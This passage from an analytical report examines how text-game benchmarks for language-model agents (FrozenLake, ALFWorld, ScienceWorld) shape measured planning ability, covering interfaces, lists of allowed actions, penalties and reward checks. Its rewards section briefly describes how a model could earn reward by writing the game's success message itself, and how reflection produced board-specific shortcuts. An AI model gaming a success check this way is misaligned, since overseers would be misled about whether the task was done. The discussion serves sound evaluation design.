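The chance of surviving all six moves is the product of the last column. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 1/20. An agent that starts by moving right three times survives those moves with chances 10/20, 4/10 and 1/4. It is then certain to survive the rest, so its overall chance is also 1/20.

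No strategy does better. As long as the agent is alive, the only reply it gets is that it is on ice, so it has no new information to act on and its strategy amounts to one fixed walk. Each walk reaches the goal on at most one of the 20 boards. Stepping back onto a tile it has already crossed is safe but teaches it nothing. An agent that moves at random is choosing at random among fixed walks, so its chance of success can't exceed that of the best one.

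The best possible chance of success on a first attempt is therefore 5 percent. On 100 such boards, a perfect agent would succeed five times on average, and usually between one and nine times. If the program printed the same boards in full, any agent that could read a map would cross all of them. Whether an agent succeeds on its first attempt at the hidden version is almost no evidence of how well it plans.

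Holt and colleagues' 4×4 boards have a few stray ice tiles, which raise the highest achievable success rate to about 8 percent if their generator picks all 20 routes equally often. The agent that always alternates right and down reaches that rate, so more reasoning would not improve it.

Hidden facts are a much better test when the agent can recover from a wrong guess. In ALFWorld, an agent that opens the wrong cabinet can keep searching. What the agent believes at the start also affects how long the search takes. Suppose a mug is in one of ten closed places, and knowledge of kitchens puts half the probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Checking the likely place first reduces the average number of openings from 5.5 to 3.5. This saving comes from knowing where people keep mugs, and we can't distinguish it from skill in planning the search by looking at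 a success rate.

### Acting on guesses and acting on observations

An agent that lacks some facts can guess them and plan all the way to the goal, or plan only as far as it has seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two policies in two text worlds where a wrong guess does no lasting damage.

The first world was Coin Collector, in which the agent walks between nine numbered rooms and picks up a coin. Each of the 100 problems had two versions. In one, the text listed every connection, in sentences such as "To the south of room_1 is room_9." In the other, the agent knew which room it was in and which room held the coin, but not how the rooms were connected. The shortest route averaged about three moves.

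The second world resembled a simplified ALFWorld and also had 100 problems. Each had five rooms, 15 receptacles and 15 objects, and the agent had to carry one object to a receptacle in a different room. There was no heating, cooling or washing. The opening text named all the rooms, receptacles and objects but left out how the rooms connected and where everything was.

An "aggressive" agent filled in every missing fact with a guess, wrote a complete plan to the goal, and replanned only when the simulator rejected a move. A "conservative" agent used only facts it had read or observed. It planned as far as those facts allowed, for instance into the next unexplored room, and then extended the plan. After rejecting a move, the simulator left the agent where it was and explained what had gone wrong, which is more helpful than "Nothing happens". Each attempt ended in success or a rejected move,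 and agents were allowed as many attempts as a logical agent could need in the worst case, which was between 9 and 12 in Coin Collector and 20 in the household world.

The table shows how language models that wrote their moves directly performed when the connections were hidden. Failed attempts and model calls are averages per problem.

| World | Model | Agent | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
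| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Collector | DeepSeek-Flash | aggressive | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| | | conservative | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | aggressive | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| | | conservative | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | aggressive | 100% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| | | conservative | 100% | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Household | DeepSeek-Flash | aggressive | 98% | 2.83 | 3.81 |
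| | | conservative | 100% | 1.33 | 5.69 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | aggressive | 100% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| | | conservative | 100% | 0.14 | 5.89 |

The aggressive and conservative agents had the same success rates. In Coin Collector, both also did about as well with the connections hidden as with the connections listed, when they solved 98 to 100 percent of problems in a single attempt. Hiding the map only made the agents less efficient. The aggressive agent had about three moves rejected per problem and the conservative one hardly any, but the aggressive agent called the model less often. It made slightly fewer calls in Coin Collector, where the room numbers give no clue to the layout, and about a third fewer in the household world, where a model can guess sensibly where slippers belong.

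The success rates are equal because the simulator lets an agent continue after a rejected move. If a rejected move ended the episode, as a hole does in FrozenLake, Qwen3.8-27B's conservative agent would still have solved all 100 Coin Collector problems, but the aggressive one would have failed every problem on which its first guess was wrong.

Simple programs without a language model also solved all 100 Coin Collector problems. One kept a map of the rooms it had seen and always walked to the nearest one it had not visited. It needed 7.15 actions on average, compared with 4.09 for a program that could see the whole map. A 100 percent success rate in this world is weak evidence of planning ability, since a short search procedure gets the same score.

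Huang and colleagues also gave the aggressive agents ten statistical hints, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of problems. Failed attempts fell by about half for the models that wrote their moves directly, and model calls dropped to roughly 2.5 per problem, around 40 percent fewer than for the conservative agents. The conservative agents never received the hints, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the hints from the benefit of acting on guesses.

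The models sometimes misused the hints. In a correct belief state, a connection that the agent has seen to be missing has probability zero, whatever the statistics say, but Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put such a connection back into its description of the world. With the hints, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. Huang and colleagues computed the hints from the test problems themselves, so all of them were accurate. Misleading hints would presumably do more harm, but the researchers did not test any.

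That result comes from a second group of agents, which wrote a PDDL description of the world and left the planning to a conventional solver. Their success rates varied more. In the household world, DeepSeek-Flash solved 75 percent of problems when it guessed and 63 percent when it didn't, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 26 percent when it guessed and 30 percent when it didn't. In the fully described version of Coin Collector, DeepSeek-Flash's conservative agent failed on 31 of 100 problems. In 30 of them, the PDDL file gave the wrong location for the agent, typically because the model had copied the starting room and not updated it, so the solver planned from the wrong room. Those 30 failures were errors in tracking the agent's location, not in guessing or planning.

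### Grids, coordinates and prose

The form of the text matters as well as its content. FrozenLake's default 4×4 board can reach a model as a drawing, with P for the player:

```
P F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The board can also be given as a list of coordinates: player at (0, 0), goal at (3, 3), holes at (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 0). Or it can be described in prose, such as "You are in the top left corner, with ice to your right and below you." The drawing and the list contain the same facts, but the model has to use them differently. Suppose the player is at (2, 1) and the model needs to check whether moving down is safe. With the list, it adds one to the row and checks that (3, 1) is not among the holes. With the drawing, it has to find the letter directly below the player in what it reads as one long string. Not counting spaces between letters, that letter comes five characters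 later on a 4×4 board and 17 characters later on a 16×16 board. But a wall of holes or a dead end is easy to see in a drawing, while with the list it has to be pieced together from coordinates. The prose version is the weakest of the three, since it leaves out most of the board.

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, cite earlier experiments in which describing the world with coordinates rather than a drawn map substantially changed both success rates and path lengths. Their own study used only a drawn map, of 19 by 21 squares, and varied the layout and the model. The agent could see two squares in every direction, and unexplored squares appeared as question marks. Squares it had seen stayed on the map for the rest of the run, so the model did not have to remember them and only had to decide where to go next.

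The easy layout had a single barrier, the medium one had an S-shaped channel with dead-end bays, and the hard one was a maze. The model chose one step at a time, without tools or code, and had 400 steps to reach a goal whose position it knew. For prompts without worked examples, the table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal and, in parentheses, the average number of steps those successful attempts took.

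| Agent | Easy (shortest path 26) | Medium (25) | Hard (24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (48) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (29) | 100% (52) | 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (60) | 0% | 100% (56) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% (189) | 0% | 30% (207) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (106) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

Stronger models have come out since, so these results are more useful for what they show about the test. GPT-5-mini never got through the medium layout but always got through the hard one, so a single layout is a poor basis for a general claim about navigation. Worked examples in the prompt also had uneven effects. With five of them, GPT-5-mini's average on the easy layout fell from 60 steps to 28, while Llama-3.3-70B's success rate fell from 100 percent to 38. Each figure rests on only about 13 attempts, so smaller differences could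 be chance.

Sandfuchs and colleagues read the gap between GPT-5's 48 steps and the shortest path's 25 as a sign that the model relied on rules of thumb instead of searching systematically. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the shortest path assumes a full view of the map. A model that sees two squares ahead cannot know that a bay is a dead end until it has gone in far enough to look. In Coin Collector, the sensible explorer needed about 75 percent more actions than the program with the map. Sandfuchs and colleagues chose not to run such an explorer, so we cannot tell from their results how much of GPT-5's detour came from poor choices.

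A second task asked the models to uncover the whole map, with no goal to reach. Random moves uncovered 54 percent of the easy layout, 46 percent of the medium one and 36 percent of the hard one, while Llama-3.3-70B uncovered 35, 16 and 16 percent. Several of the weaker models tended to move up or right until they reached a corner, where they repeated the same moves, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. The map showed the walls, so forgetting them cannot explain the repetition.

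The prompt in this study contained only the current map and the one before it. When Sandfuchs and colleagues included more of the history, the models became distracted and got stuck in loops. Cutting the history is safe here because the latest map contains everything the agent has discovered. The same cut in ALFWorld would remove facts that appear nowhere else, such as which drawers were empty and where the second mug was.

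## Letting the agent act: command templates, lists of allowed actions and rejected moves

After each observation, the agent must reply with a command the environment can interpret. FrozenLake has four commands. ALFWorld's commands are short sentences that name objects, so a single kitchen can have a hundred or more, of which only a handful work at any moment. The designer decides how much help the agent gets in finding the commands that work and what the penalty is for one that doesn't. Either choice can change an agent's score even if its plan is good.

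### ALFWorld's commands

Every ALFWorld command fits an action template, a pattern with slots for objects and receptacles:

| Template | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| go to (receptacle) | moves the agent there |
| open (receptacle), close (receptacle) | opens or closes a door or drawer |
| take (object) from (receptacle) | picks the object up |
| put (object) in/on (receptacle) | puts it down |
| clean (object) with (receptacle) | washes it at a sink or basin |
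| heat (object) with (receptacle) | heats it in a microwave |
| cool (object) with (receptacle) | cools it in a fridge |
| use (object) | switches on a lamp |
| examine (object or receptacle) | describes it |
| inventory, look | report what the agent is carrying and where it is |

Some of ALFWorld's text commands stand for many physical actions. The robot in ALFRED, the 3D benchmark behind ALFWorld, can only step forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up, put down, open, close or switch objects on and off. To heat a mug, it takes roughly these actions: open the microwave, put the mug in, close the door, switch the microwave on, switch it off, open the door, take the mug out and close the door. In the text game, "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" covers all eight. "Go to" covers even more. When Shridhar and colleagues ran their agent BUTLER in the simulator, a conventional shortest-path program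 turned each "go to" into steps and turns, using a map of the room that the researchers had prepared in advance.

Success in ALFWorld therefore doesn't show that the agent knows to shut the microwave before switching it on, or that it could find its way around a table. A Heat & Place task reduces to six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. Shridhar and colleagues used these subgoals in the rule-based program they wrote to teach BUTLER, and they describe writing such a program as fairly straightforward. A current language model can presumably list the subgoals for every task type. Carrying them out is harder, because the agent doesn't know where anything is and has to keep track of where it has already looked.

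### One state, three interfaces

In the kitchen from the ALFWorld episode at the start of this report, the agent's goal is to put a clean mug in a cabinet. It has looked at the countertop, where it saw bread and a knife, and has just opened cabinet 1, which holds mug 1 and plate 1. The right next command is "take mug 1 from cabinet 1".

With a free-text interface, the agent knows the goal and the game's replies so far, but has to guess which commands the game accepts. "Grab the mug" and "wash the mug in the sink" are both sensible attempts, but the game would answer each with "Nothing happens" because neither uses its wording. The second also skips two commands, taking the mug and going to the sink.

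If the prompt includes the templates, the agent knows the verbs and has to fill in the slots. It has seen four objects and five receptacles. The five templates that take an object and a receptacle give 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 commands, and the others add about 30. About ten of these roughly 130 well-formed commands would work.

The third interface prints those ten. An admissible action is a command that the environment would accept in the current state, and the game engine can list them all because it stores the state as logical facts. Here the list would look something like this:

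```
close cabinet 1
examine cabinet 1
go to cabinet 2
go to countertop 1
go to microwave 1
go to sinkbasin 1
inventory
look
take mug 1 from cabinet 1
take plate 1 from cabinet 1
```

An agent choosing at random from a list of ten allowed actions would pick the right command one time in ten, compared with one in 130 if it had only the templates. An agent planning three commands ahead has 1,000 possible sequences to consider with ten options per state, and about 2.2 million with 130. The planner that Holt and colleagues test on ALFWorld receives a list of allowed actions, and its language model proposes a few of them at each step. Four proposals per step and a depth of three leave 64 sequences to simulate.

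The list also contains information about the state. "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" is missing until the agent stands at the sink holding the mug, so the agent can tell that something else has to come first. An agent could wash the mug by choosing any command that starts with "clean" as soon as one appears, without knowing what washing requires. The list also clears up the ambiguity of "Nothing happens". At a closed cabinet, it includes "open cabinet 1" and no "take" command, so an agent that reads it will not conclude that the mug is elsewhere.

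A mug in a closed drawer adds no "take" command to the list until the agent opens the drawer, so the search is about as long as it would be without the list. The list is more useful when the prompt drops old messages, because its "go to" commands repeat on every turn the names of nearly all the receptacles in the room, which the first message gave. This matters for *GraphHCA* (2026), a study of training agents by reinforcement learning, whose prompt keeps at most the two latest pairs of observation and action. The agent can always see that drawer 7 exists, but the list doesn't show whether it has already looked inside.

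In FrozenLake and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, an agent learns nothing about the current state from a list of moves that never changes. *GraphHCA* offers the same four moves on every turn in Sokoban, including moves into a wall, but its list in ALFWorld changes with the state.

### Why ALFWorld's first agent wrote its own commands

Shridhar and colleagues tried several interfaces in 2020. They first trained BUTLER by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the goal, while it composed each command token by token. They put the probability of producing a valid ten-token command by chance at 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴, equivalent to making one right choice in about 20,700 at each of ten positions. Because its commands were almost never accepted, BUTLER almost never reached a reward and made no meaningful progress. They then trained it to imitate the rule-based program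 instead.

They also trained agents that picked from the engine's list of candidate commands. These agents quickly overfitted, did not learn what objects are for or what has to be true before a command works, and completed no tasks in the 3D simulator. The remaining option, filling in every template, produced thousands of commands per step in some scenes. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that an ALFWorld task can have 50 or more locations. With 50 receptacles and 20 objects, the five two-slot templates alone give 5,000 commands.

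The 10⁻⁴⁴ figure describes a network that has not yet learned to write commands, so it matters less for a pretrained language model, which easily writes "take mug 1 from cabinet 1" after seeing one example. The overfitting result is more relevant, but it takes up only a few lines of an appendix and has two possible explanations. The agents may have learned nothing about preconditions because the list included only actions whose preconditions were already met. Or they may have failed in the simulator because it had no engine to supply a list, and the researchers would have had to write rules by hand to produce one. In either case, a score earned with a list may not carry over to a world that doesn't provide one.

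BUTLER's own commands often failed, and the environment's replies contained no useful information. An agent that always writes its most probable command will then repeat the failed one. Shridhar and colleagues addressed this with beam search, which keeps several likely candidates while generating text. After a failed command, BUTLER generated ten alternatives and tried the five most probable in order until one succeeded. This raised its success rate in text games from 19 to 40 percent in familiar rooms and from 22 to 37 percent in new ones.

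About half of BUTLER's score in familiar rooms depended on retrying failed commands with beam search, which did not change what the agent had learned. Some of the gain probably came from correcting misspelled names. But beam search accepts the first alternative that has any effect, even if it is a different action, so some of the gain may have come from just getting the agent unstuck. On Pick Two & Place in familiar rooms, BUTLER did better without beam search, scoring 38 percent rather than 29. If the failed alternatives did not count as steps, BUTLER also got up to five extra guesses each time a command failed.

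### Scores with and without the list

Much recent reinforcement-learning work on ALFWorld includes the list of admissible actions in the prompt. Four 2026 studies use nearly the same prompt: *GraphHCA*, *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. It gives the task, a few recent observations and actions, the current observation and the admissible actions, and tells the model to reason and then choose one of those actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* also removes the "help" command from the list so the agent doesn't spend a step on it.

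With this prompt, small models reach high scores after training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, *GraphHCA* reports 95.7 percent and Dupty and colleagues report 94.0 percent. These scores don't measure whether the model can tell for itself which commands are possible.

Agents can still choose invalid commands when the prompt lists the admissible ones. Dupty and colleagues recorded every command during training. After 25 training updates, about 46 percent of an agent's steps still got the reply "Nothing happens", although the prompt listed the admissible commands each time. After 100 updates the figure was 31 percent. They also tested agents at intervals on 128 episodes in familiar rooms. They compared three agents: one that received a small penalty in training whenever the environment's reply repeated an earlier one, one trained the same way without the penalty, and one trained by GiGPO, an earlier method.

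| Agent | Commands that were admissible | Episodes solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty, 100 updates | 68.0% | 39.1% |
| Penalty, 100 updates | 82.4% | 57.8% |
| GiGPO, fully trained | 98.0% | 89.1% |
| Penalty, fully trained | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Early in training, the agent with a larger share of legal commands also solves more games, though it is hard to say which causes which. Among fully trained agents, the share of legal commands is a poor guide to how good the plan is. The GiGPO agent's commands were legal slightly more often, yet it solved fewer games. Nearly all of its commands were legal, and it failed mainly by repeating itself.

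Other researchers give the agent command templates but no list of allowed actions. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that names ten "skills", such as "take [object] from [object]", and the model must reply with one of them. Llama-3.2-3B solved 2.32 percent of tasks with this prompt without fine-tuning. A smaller model from the same family, fine-tuned on demonstrations, solved 51.78 percent.

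The gap between these figures and the 94 or 96 percent above doesn't measure the value of the list, because the models and their training also differ. The interface differs even within Jang and colleagues' comparison, where one baseline gets its knowledge of possible actions directly from the environment. Dupty and colleagues quote 4.1 percent for untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B from an earlier paper by the developers of the same software. If that test used the software's usual prompt, a small model does very badly even with the list. A fair test would run one model through the same games with and without the list and count the rejected commands both times.

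Jang and colleagues' prompt also illustrates how a format error can be mistaken for a planning error. It gives the command formats "put [object] on [object]" and "toggle [object]", but the accepted commands in Shridhar and colleagues' example games are "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1" and "use desklamp 1". Every ALFWorld task type ends with one of these two commands. If the game required the exact wording and no program translated the model's replies, an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail every game at the final command. Fine-tuning on demonstrations would teach the model the accepted wording along with the plans. This may not be what happened, because an untrained 3B model that has to answer without reasoning first could easily score 2 percent for other reasons, and the success rate alone does not distinguish between these causes.

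The wording of commands has also changed over time. Dupty and colleagues publish an episode in which the agent finishes by writing "move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1", where the 2020 games use "put". A language model that learned the older form from published transcripts would get the mug ready but be unable to put it down, unless the prompt included the list of allowed actions or the new template.

### What happens to a rejected command

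The rule for bad moves varies a good deal between environments. The table covers four text environments and one version of ALFWorld that shows images. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. *GTR* (2025) adapted ALFWorld to study the training of models that see images.

| Environment | Bad move | Result | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
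| ALFWorld | preconditions not met | "Nothing happens"; the step is gone | Dupty and colleagues |
| WebShop | click on something not on the page | the same page again, with no message | Dupty and colleagues |
| FrozenLake | move off the board | the player stays put; the turn is gone | *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* |
| FrozenLake | reply in the wrong format | the board stays the same; the turn is gone | *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* |
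| ScienceWorld | unknown command | a rejection message and a list of valid verbs that match | *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* |
| ScienceWorld | same command three turns in a row | the episode ends | *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* |
| ALFWorld with images | illegal command | the scene stays the same; the reward drops by 1 | *GTR* |

The most common rule is to ignore a rejected command but still count it as a step. An occasional slip does little harm under this rule, but an agent that doesn't notice its mistakes can lose many steps. In a game published by Dupty and colleagues, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent trained without the penalty had picked up the mug by its third command, but then went to the sink and kept trying to go to where it already was. It got "Nothing happens" on 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the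 mug. The agent trained with the penalty went to the fridge and finished in eight steps. The first agent's plan did fail, but a person watching would say it had stopped planning after the third command.

FrozenLake gives clearer feedback on rejected moves, because the next message includes a note that the player hit the edge or that the reply was invalid. Trying to move off the board is not always a mistake, since it can be the safest move on slippery ice.

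The ScienceWorld set-up gives the agent the most help. The simulator accepts 18 command templates, and two further commands, "help" and "objects", are free and list the valid actions and the things the agent can refer to. The agent can therefore wait until it is stuck to ask for the list of valid actions. A log of those requests would show when the agent needed help with the commands, information that neither of the usual ALFWorld prompts provides.

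Rules like these also make error rates hard to compare. In ALFWorld, Dupty and colleagues count a step as invalid if the environment's reply is "Nothing happens" or the model's output contains no readable command. WebShop has no failure message, so there they count only unreadable outputs and miss clicks on buttons that don't exist. Their invalid-action rates are between 2.8 and 4.1 percent in ALFWorld and below 0.2 percent in WebShop.

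One benchmark built on PDDL has a stricter rule, which ends the episode at the first inapplicable action. Dupty and colleagues' counts allow an estimate of how that rule would affect ALFWorld scores. In 128 episodes in familiar rooms, the penalty agent had at least one command rejected in 18 and the GiGPO agent in 11. Depending on how many of those episodes failed anyway, the penalty agent would have solved between 81 and 86 percent under the strict rule, and the GiGPO agent between 80 and 89 percent. The penalty agent's six-point lead under the usual rule could therefore disappear or reverse. An agent trained under the strict rule would probably have learned to be more careful, so the estimate applies to these two agents and not to the methods used to train them.

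Some designers replace invalid commands instead of penalizing them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a model proposes alternatives to an expert's command for use as training data. If a proposal is not on ALFWorld's list of admissible commands, the software replaces it with a random command from the list. This is harmless in training data, but in an evaluation it would credit the agent with legal moves it never wrote.

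### Several moves in one answer

The interfaces so far take one command at a time. *RAGEN* lets the model send up to ten FrozenLake moves at once, and the environment carries them out before the model sees the board again. The main training runs allow at most five moves per answer, and at most five answers and ten moves in total.

On ice that isn't slippery, batching costs a careful agent nothing, because it can work out every intermediate board in its head. On slippery ice, the agent commits to later moves without knowing where the earlier ones left it. Suppose the player on the default map has reached the bottom row and needs to go right twice:

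```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H P F G
```

With the default odds of slipping, the answer "right, right" reaches the goal with probability 1/9. It also has a 1/9 chance of ending in a hole, because the player may slide up on the first move, onto the tile below a hole, and slide up again on the second. An agent that sees the board after the first move can respond to the slide by moving down, which from that tile can only lead to ice. This removes the risk of falling into a hole and leaves the chance of reaching the goal in two moves at 1/9.

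The prompt doesn't prevent the agent from sending one move at a time, but with a limit of five answers it would then get only five moves. A 4×4 board with the start and goal in opposite corners takes at least six. To finish such a board, the agent has to combine moves in at least one answer, so it doesn't see the board after every move.

*RAGEN* measured how batch size affects small models. The researchers trained each model on Sokoban, then tested it on 256 boards of each game.

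| Moves allowed per answer | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 33.6% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 19.5% |

The researchers conclude that five or six moves per answer work best because they leave room for planning. The results for Sokoban, where nothing slips, fit that explanation, but those for FrozenLake are little evidence either way. If the usual limits on answers and total moves applied, going from one move per answer to two also raised the maximum per episode from five moves to ten, so the higher score may reflect how far the agent could travel more than planning. From two moves up, the scores stay between 18 and 21 percent, and with 256 boards a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The models had also never trained on FrozenLake, so they may not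 have learned to use the feedback that smaller batches would give them.

Two episodes published with the study suggest this. In one, a model with half a billion parameters kept sending the same plan, regardless of the board's state after each answer. In the other, a model with seven billion parameters sent a poor command but reached the goal because it happened to slide there on the ice.

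## Rewards and success checks

FrozenLake's sparse reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, so a model that slides there by luck earns a reward of 1, the same as a model that planned every move. The environment calculates the reward from its own record of the world, so the agent's claims of success should have no effect.

### Checking the world instead of the transcript

ALFWorld's engine checks the task "put a clean mug in cabinet" by searching its stored facts for a mug that is clean and in a cabinet. An agent that writes "I have put the clean mug in the cabinet" gets the reply "Nothing happens", because the game has no such command.

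Evaluators like this kind of check because it applies the same standard to every agent, however the agent completes the task. The agent can search the drawers in any order, use any mug and leave all the doors open. A benchmark that compared the agent's commands with an expert's would give a lower score to a good plan that the expert hadn't thought of.

A success check should use the game's own record of the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, a successful FrozenLake episode ends with a message that the agent reached the goal. If a scoring program searched the whole transcript for that message, a model could earn the reward by writing the message itself, and reinforcement learning would make this more frequent. The researchers avoided the problem by using the score that the game records on each turn, and kept the text search only as a last resort for scoring offline.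 They don't report how often models wrote the message themselves. Anyone who has only saved transcripts can search just the environment's messages or, if the ice isn't slippery, replay the commands on the same board.

### Near misses and hopeless runs

An ALFWorld agent that finds and washes a mug but reaches the step limit while carrying it back to the cabinet scores 0, as does an agent that spends the whole episode trying to open a countertop. Averaging over many games doesn't recover this difference, so two agents with the same success rate may have quite different faults.

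The text often contains what the reward leaves out. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a FrozenLake episode scores 0 whether the agent falls into a hole or uses up its eight moves, but the last message states which of the two happened. After a failure, the model reads the record, writes down what to change and tries the same board again. The researchers also train it to reproduce its successful second attempts without the notes. They compared this method with training on the reward alone, using 100 new instances of each game:

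| Model | Game | Reward alone | With written reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-7B | FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The written reflection seems to have helped by diagnosing the failure. When the researchers replaced it with the raw record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better, Qwen3-4B's FrozenLake score fell to 0.60, so access to the failed attempt was not enough to produce the gain.

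At first the researchers had the model reflect on its successes as well as its failures. It sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current board but were useless on others. The success check was correct, since the agent did reach the goal, but the reward reinforced the shortcuts instead of planning. The researchers then limited reflection to failed attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* tries to get more out of the single number by dividing it. The model grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on several skills, which in FrozenLake include finding a safe path, recognizing holes and keeping track of its position. If the attempt earned reward R and skill k got grade gₖ, that skill's share is

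R · (gₖ − 1) / Σⱼ (gⱼ − 1),

where the sum runs over all the skills. The shares always add up to R, so the model can't raise its total by grading itself generously.

Dividing a sparse reward among skills can't distinguish between failures. An agent that falls one step from the goal and an agent that falls on its first move both have R = 0, so every skill's share is 0, whatever the grades. The method still treats the two failures somewhat differently, because it concentrates the training signal around the turn that the model marks as decisive for each skill. On FrozenLake it raised the best validation score by 9.8 points over training on the plain reward, with a 95 percent interval of 7.0 to 12.8. The interval accounts for the choice of test boards but not for variation between training runs. The method also lets the model retry after failures, so dividing the reward may account for only part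 of the gain.

### The price of a fall

Gymnasium lets users configure FrozenLake's rewards. The Farama Foundation gives the default as `reward_schedule=(1, 0, 0)`, for the goal, a hole and a frozen tile respectively. Falling into a hole therefore carries no penalty beyond losing the chance to reach the goal in that episode. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* uses the same values. In TextFrozenLake, the hidden-map version from Holt and colleagues, the agent loses 1 point for falling into a hole. Every other step that doesn't reach the goal scores 0, even if the agent bumps into the edge of the board or runs out of time, which happens after 24 steps on a 4×4 board.

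The penalty for falling into a hole changes the best behavior. Suppose an agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls. If falling gives a reward of 0, the agent's expected reward is p, so trying is always worthwhile. If falling gives −1, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. On a first attempt at one of these hidden 4×4 boards, even the best agent succeeds at most about 8 percent of the time, so its expected reward for trying is at most about −0.84. With a single attempt, it would do better to walk into the wall until time ran out, which gives a reward of 0.

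Holt and colleagues let each agent attempt the same board repeatedly, so early falls are worthwhile because they reveal where the holes are. The return is the number of successes minus the number of falls over a fixed number of steps.

### Reading the TextFrozenLake returns

The main experiment gave each agent 300 steps on a 4×4 board with hole probability 0.9, using GPT-4o throughout. After each episode, the researchers' planner writes down short facts such as "(1,0) is a hole", which it uses to simulate several moves ahead before each move. A simpler version, ReAct with facts, keeps the facts but doesn't look ahead. Two earlier search methods, Tree of Thoughts and Retrieval-Augmented Planning (RAP), use the model to explore possible moves but don't build up such a list of facts.

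| Agent | Return over 300 steps | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner with facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 11.4 to 52.2 |
| ReAct with facts | 20.2 | 8.0 to 32.4 |
| *Always walks into the wall (deduced, not tested)* | *0* | |
| Tree of Thoughts | −56.2 | −61.0 to −51.4 |
| Reflexion | −61.1 | −65.9 to −56.3 |
| Random moves | −80.0 | −84.5 to −75.5 |
| RAP | −83.3 | −104.2 to −62.3 |
| ReAct | −265.2 | −298.8 to −231.6 |

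The wall-walking agent is hypothetical, and its score follows from the published rules. It chooses "up" at the start square on every step, so it stays there and scores 0 each time. It never reaches the goal, yet its return is higher than those of ReAct, Reflexion and both search methods. Without a penalty for falling into a hole, as in Gymnasium, the wall-walking agent would still score 0, but Reflexion would score higher because it sometimes reached the goal.

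ReAct's score of −265.2 means it fell at least 265 times in 300 steps, so more than 85 percent of its attempts must have ended on the first move. It keeps no memory between episodes and can repeat the same fatal step indefinitely. The random agent did much better, mainly because it wastes moves. On the board from the case study, two of the four possible moves from the start bump into the edge. Under the published rules, a random agent there lasts about 3.7 steps per attempt and reaches the goal once in 683 attempts. Its expected return over 300 steps is about −81, close to the published average of −80. Both agents score close to −1 per attempt, so the 185-point gap between them mostly reflects how quickly they fall.

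The shortest route takes six steps, so no agent can exceed 50 successes in 300 steps. An agent that has to discover the holes will usually get fewer. In the case study, the planner fell four times in its first ten steps. Perfect play from then on would have given 48 successes in the remaining 290 steps, for a return of 44. The planner's average of 31.8 is therefore a good result. The upper end of its interval, 52.2, is above the maximum possible return, which can happen because the interval is symmetric around the average and doesn't account for the maximum. The interval's width also shows how much the runs varied.

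The intervals for the planner and ReAct with facts overlap, and their averages differ by only about one standard error, so the experiment is weak evidence that looking ahead helps once an agent has the facts. Remembering the holes clearly helps, because both agents with facts finished far above the rest.

Holt and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of random seeds behind these figures. They report ten in the caption of the main results but three in the description of the experiments. According to an appendix, most experiments use three seeds and the main comparison uses ten, which partly reconciles the two numbers. They also report one ALFWorld average return, 10.42 ± 1.43, once as a single-seed result and once as an average over three seeds.

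Rescaling the returns makes them harder to interpret. To compare boards of different sizes, the researchers set the random agent's score to 0 and the best agent's to 100. On that scale, using the main results above, Reflexion gets about 17, which looks like modest progress, but the wall-walker would get about 72. In another appendix, they divide each agent's return by the highest return in the same environment and call the result a normalized success rate. The planner then scores 100 percent on TextFrozenLake, although its return of 31.8 is only 64 percent of the ceiling. Separate counts of successes, falls and timeouts would avoid these problems.

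A return over a fixed number of steps also differs from a success rate when failures carry no penalty. In ALFWorld, Holt and colleagues gave each agent 300 steps on each of the 134 evaluation tasks, restarting the task after every episode.

| Agent | Tasks solved at least once | Average return per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
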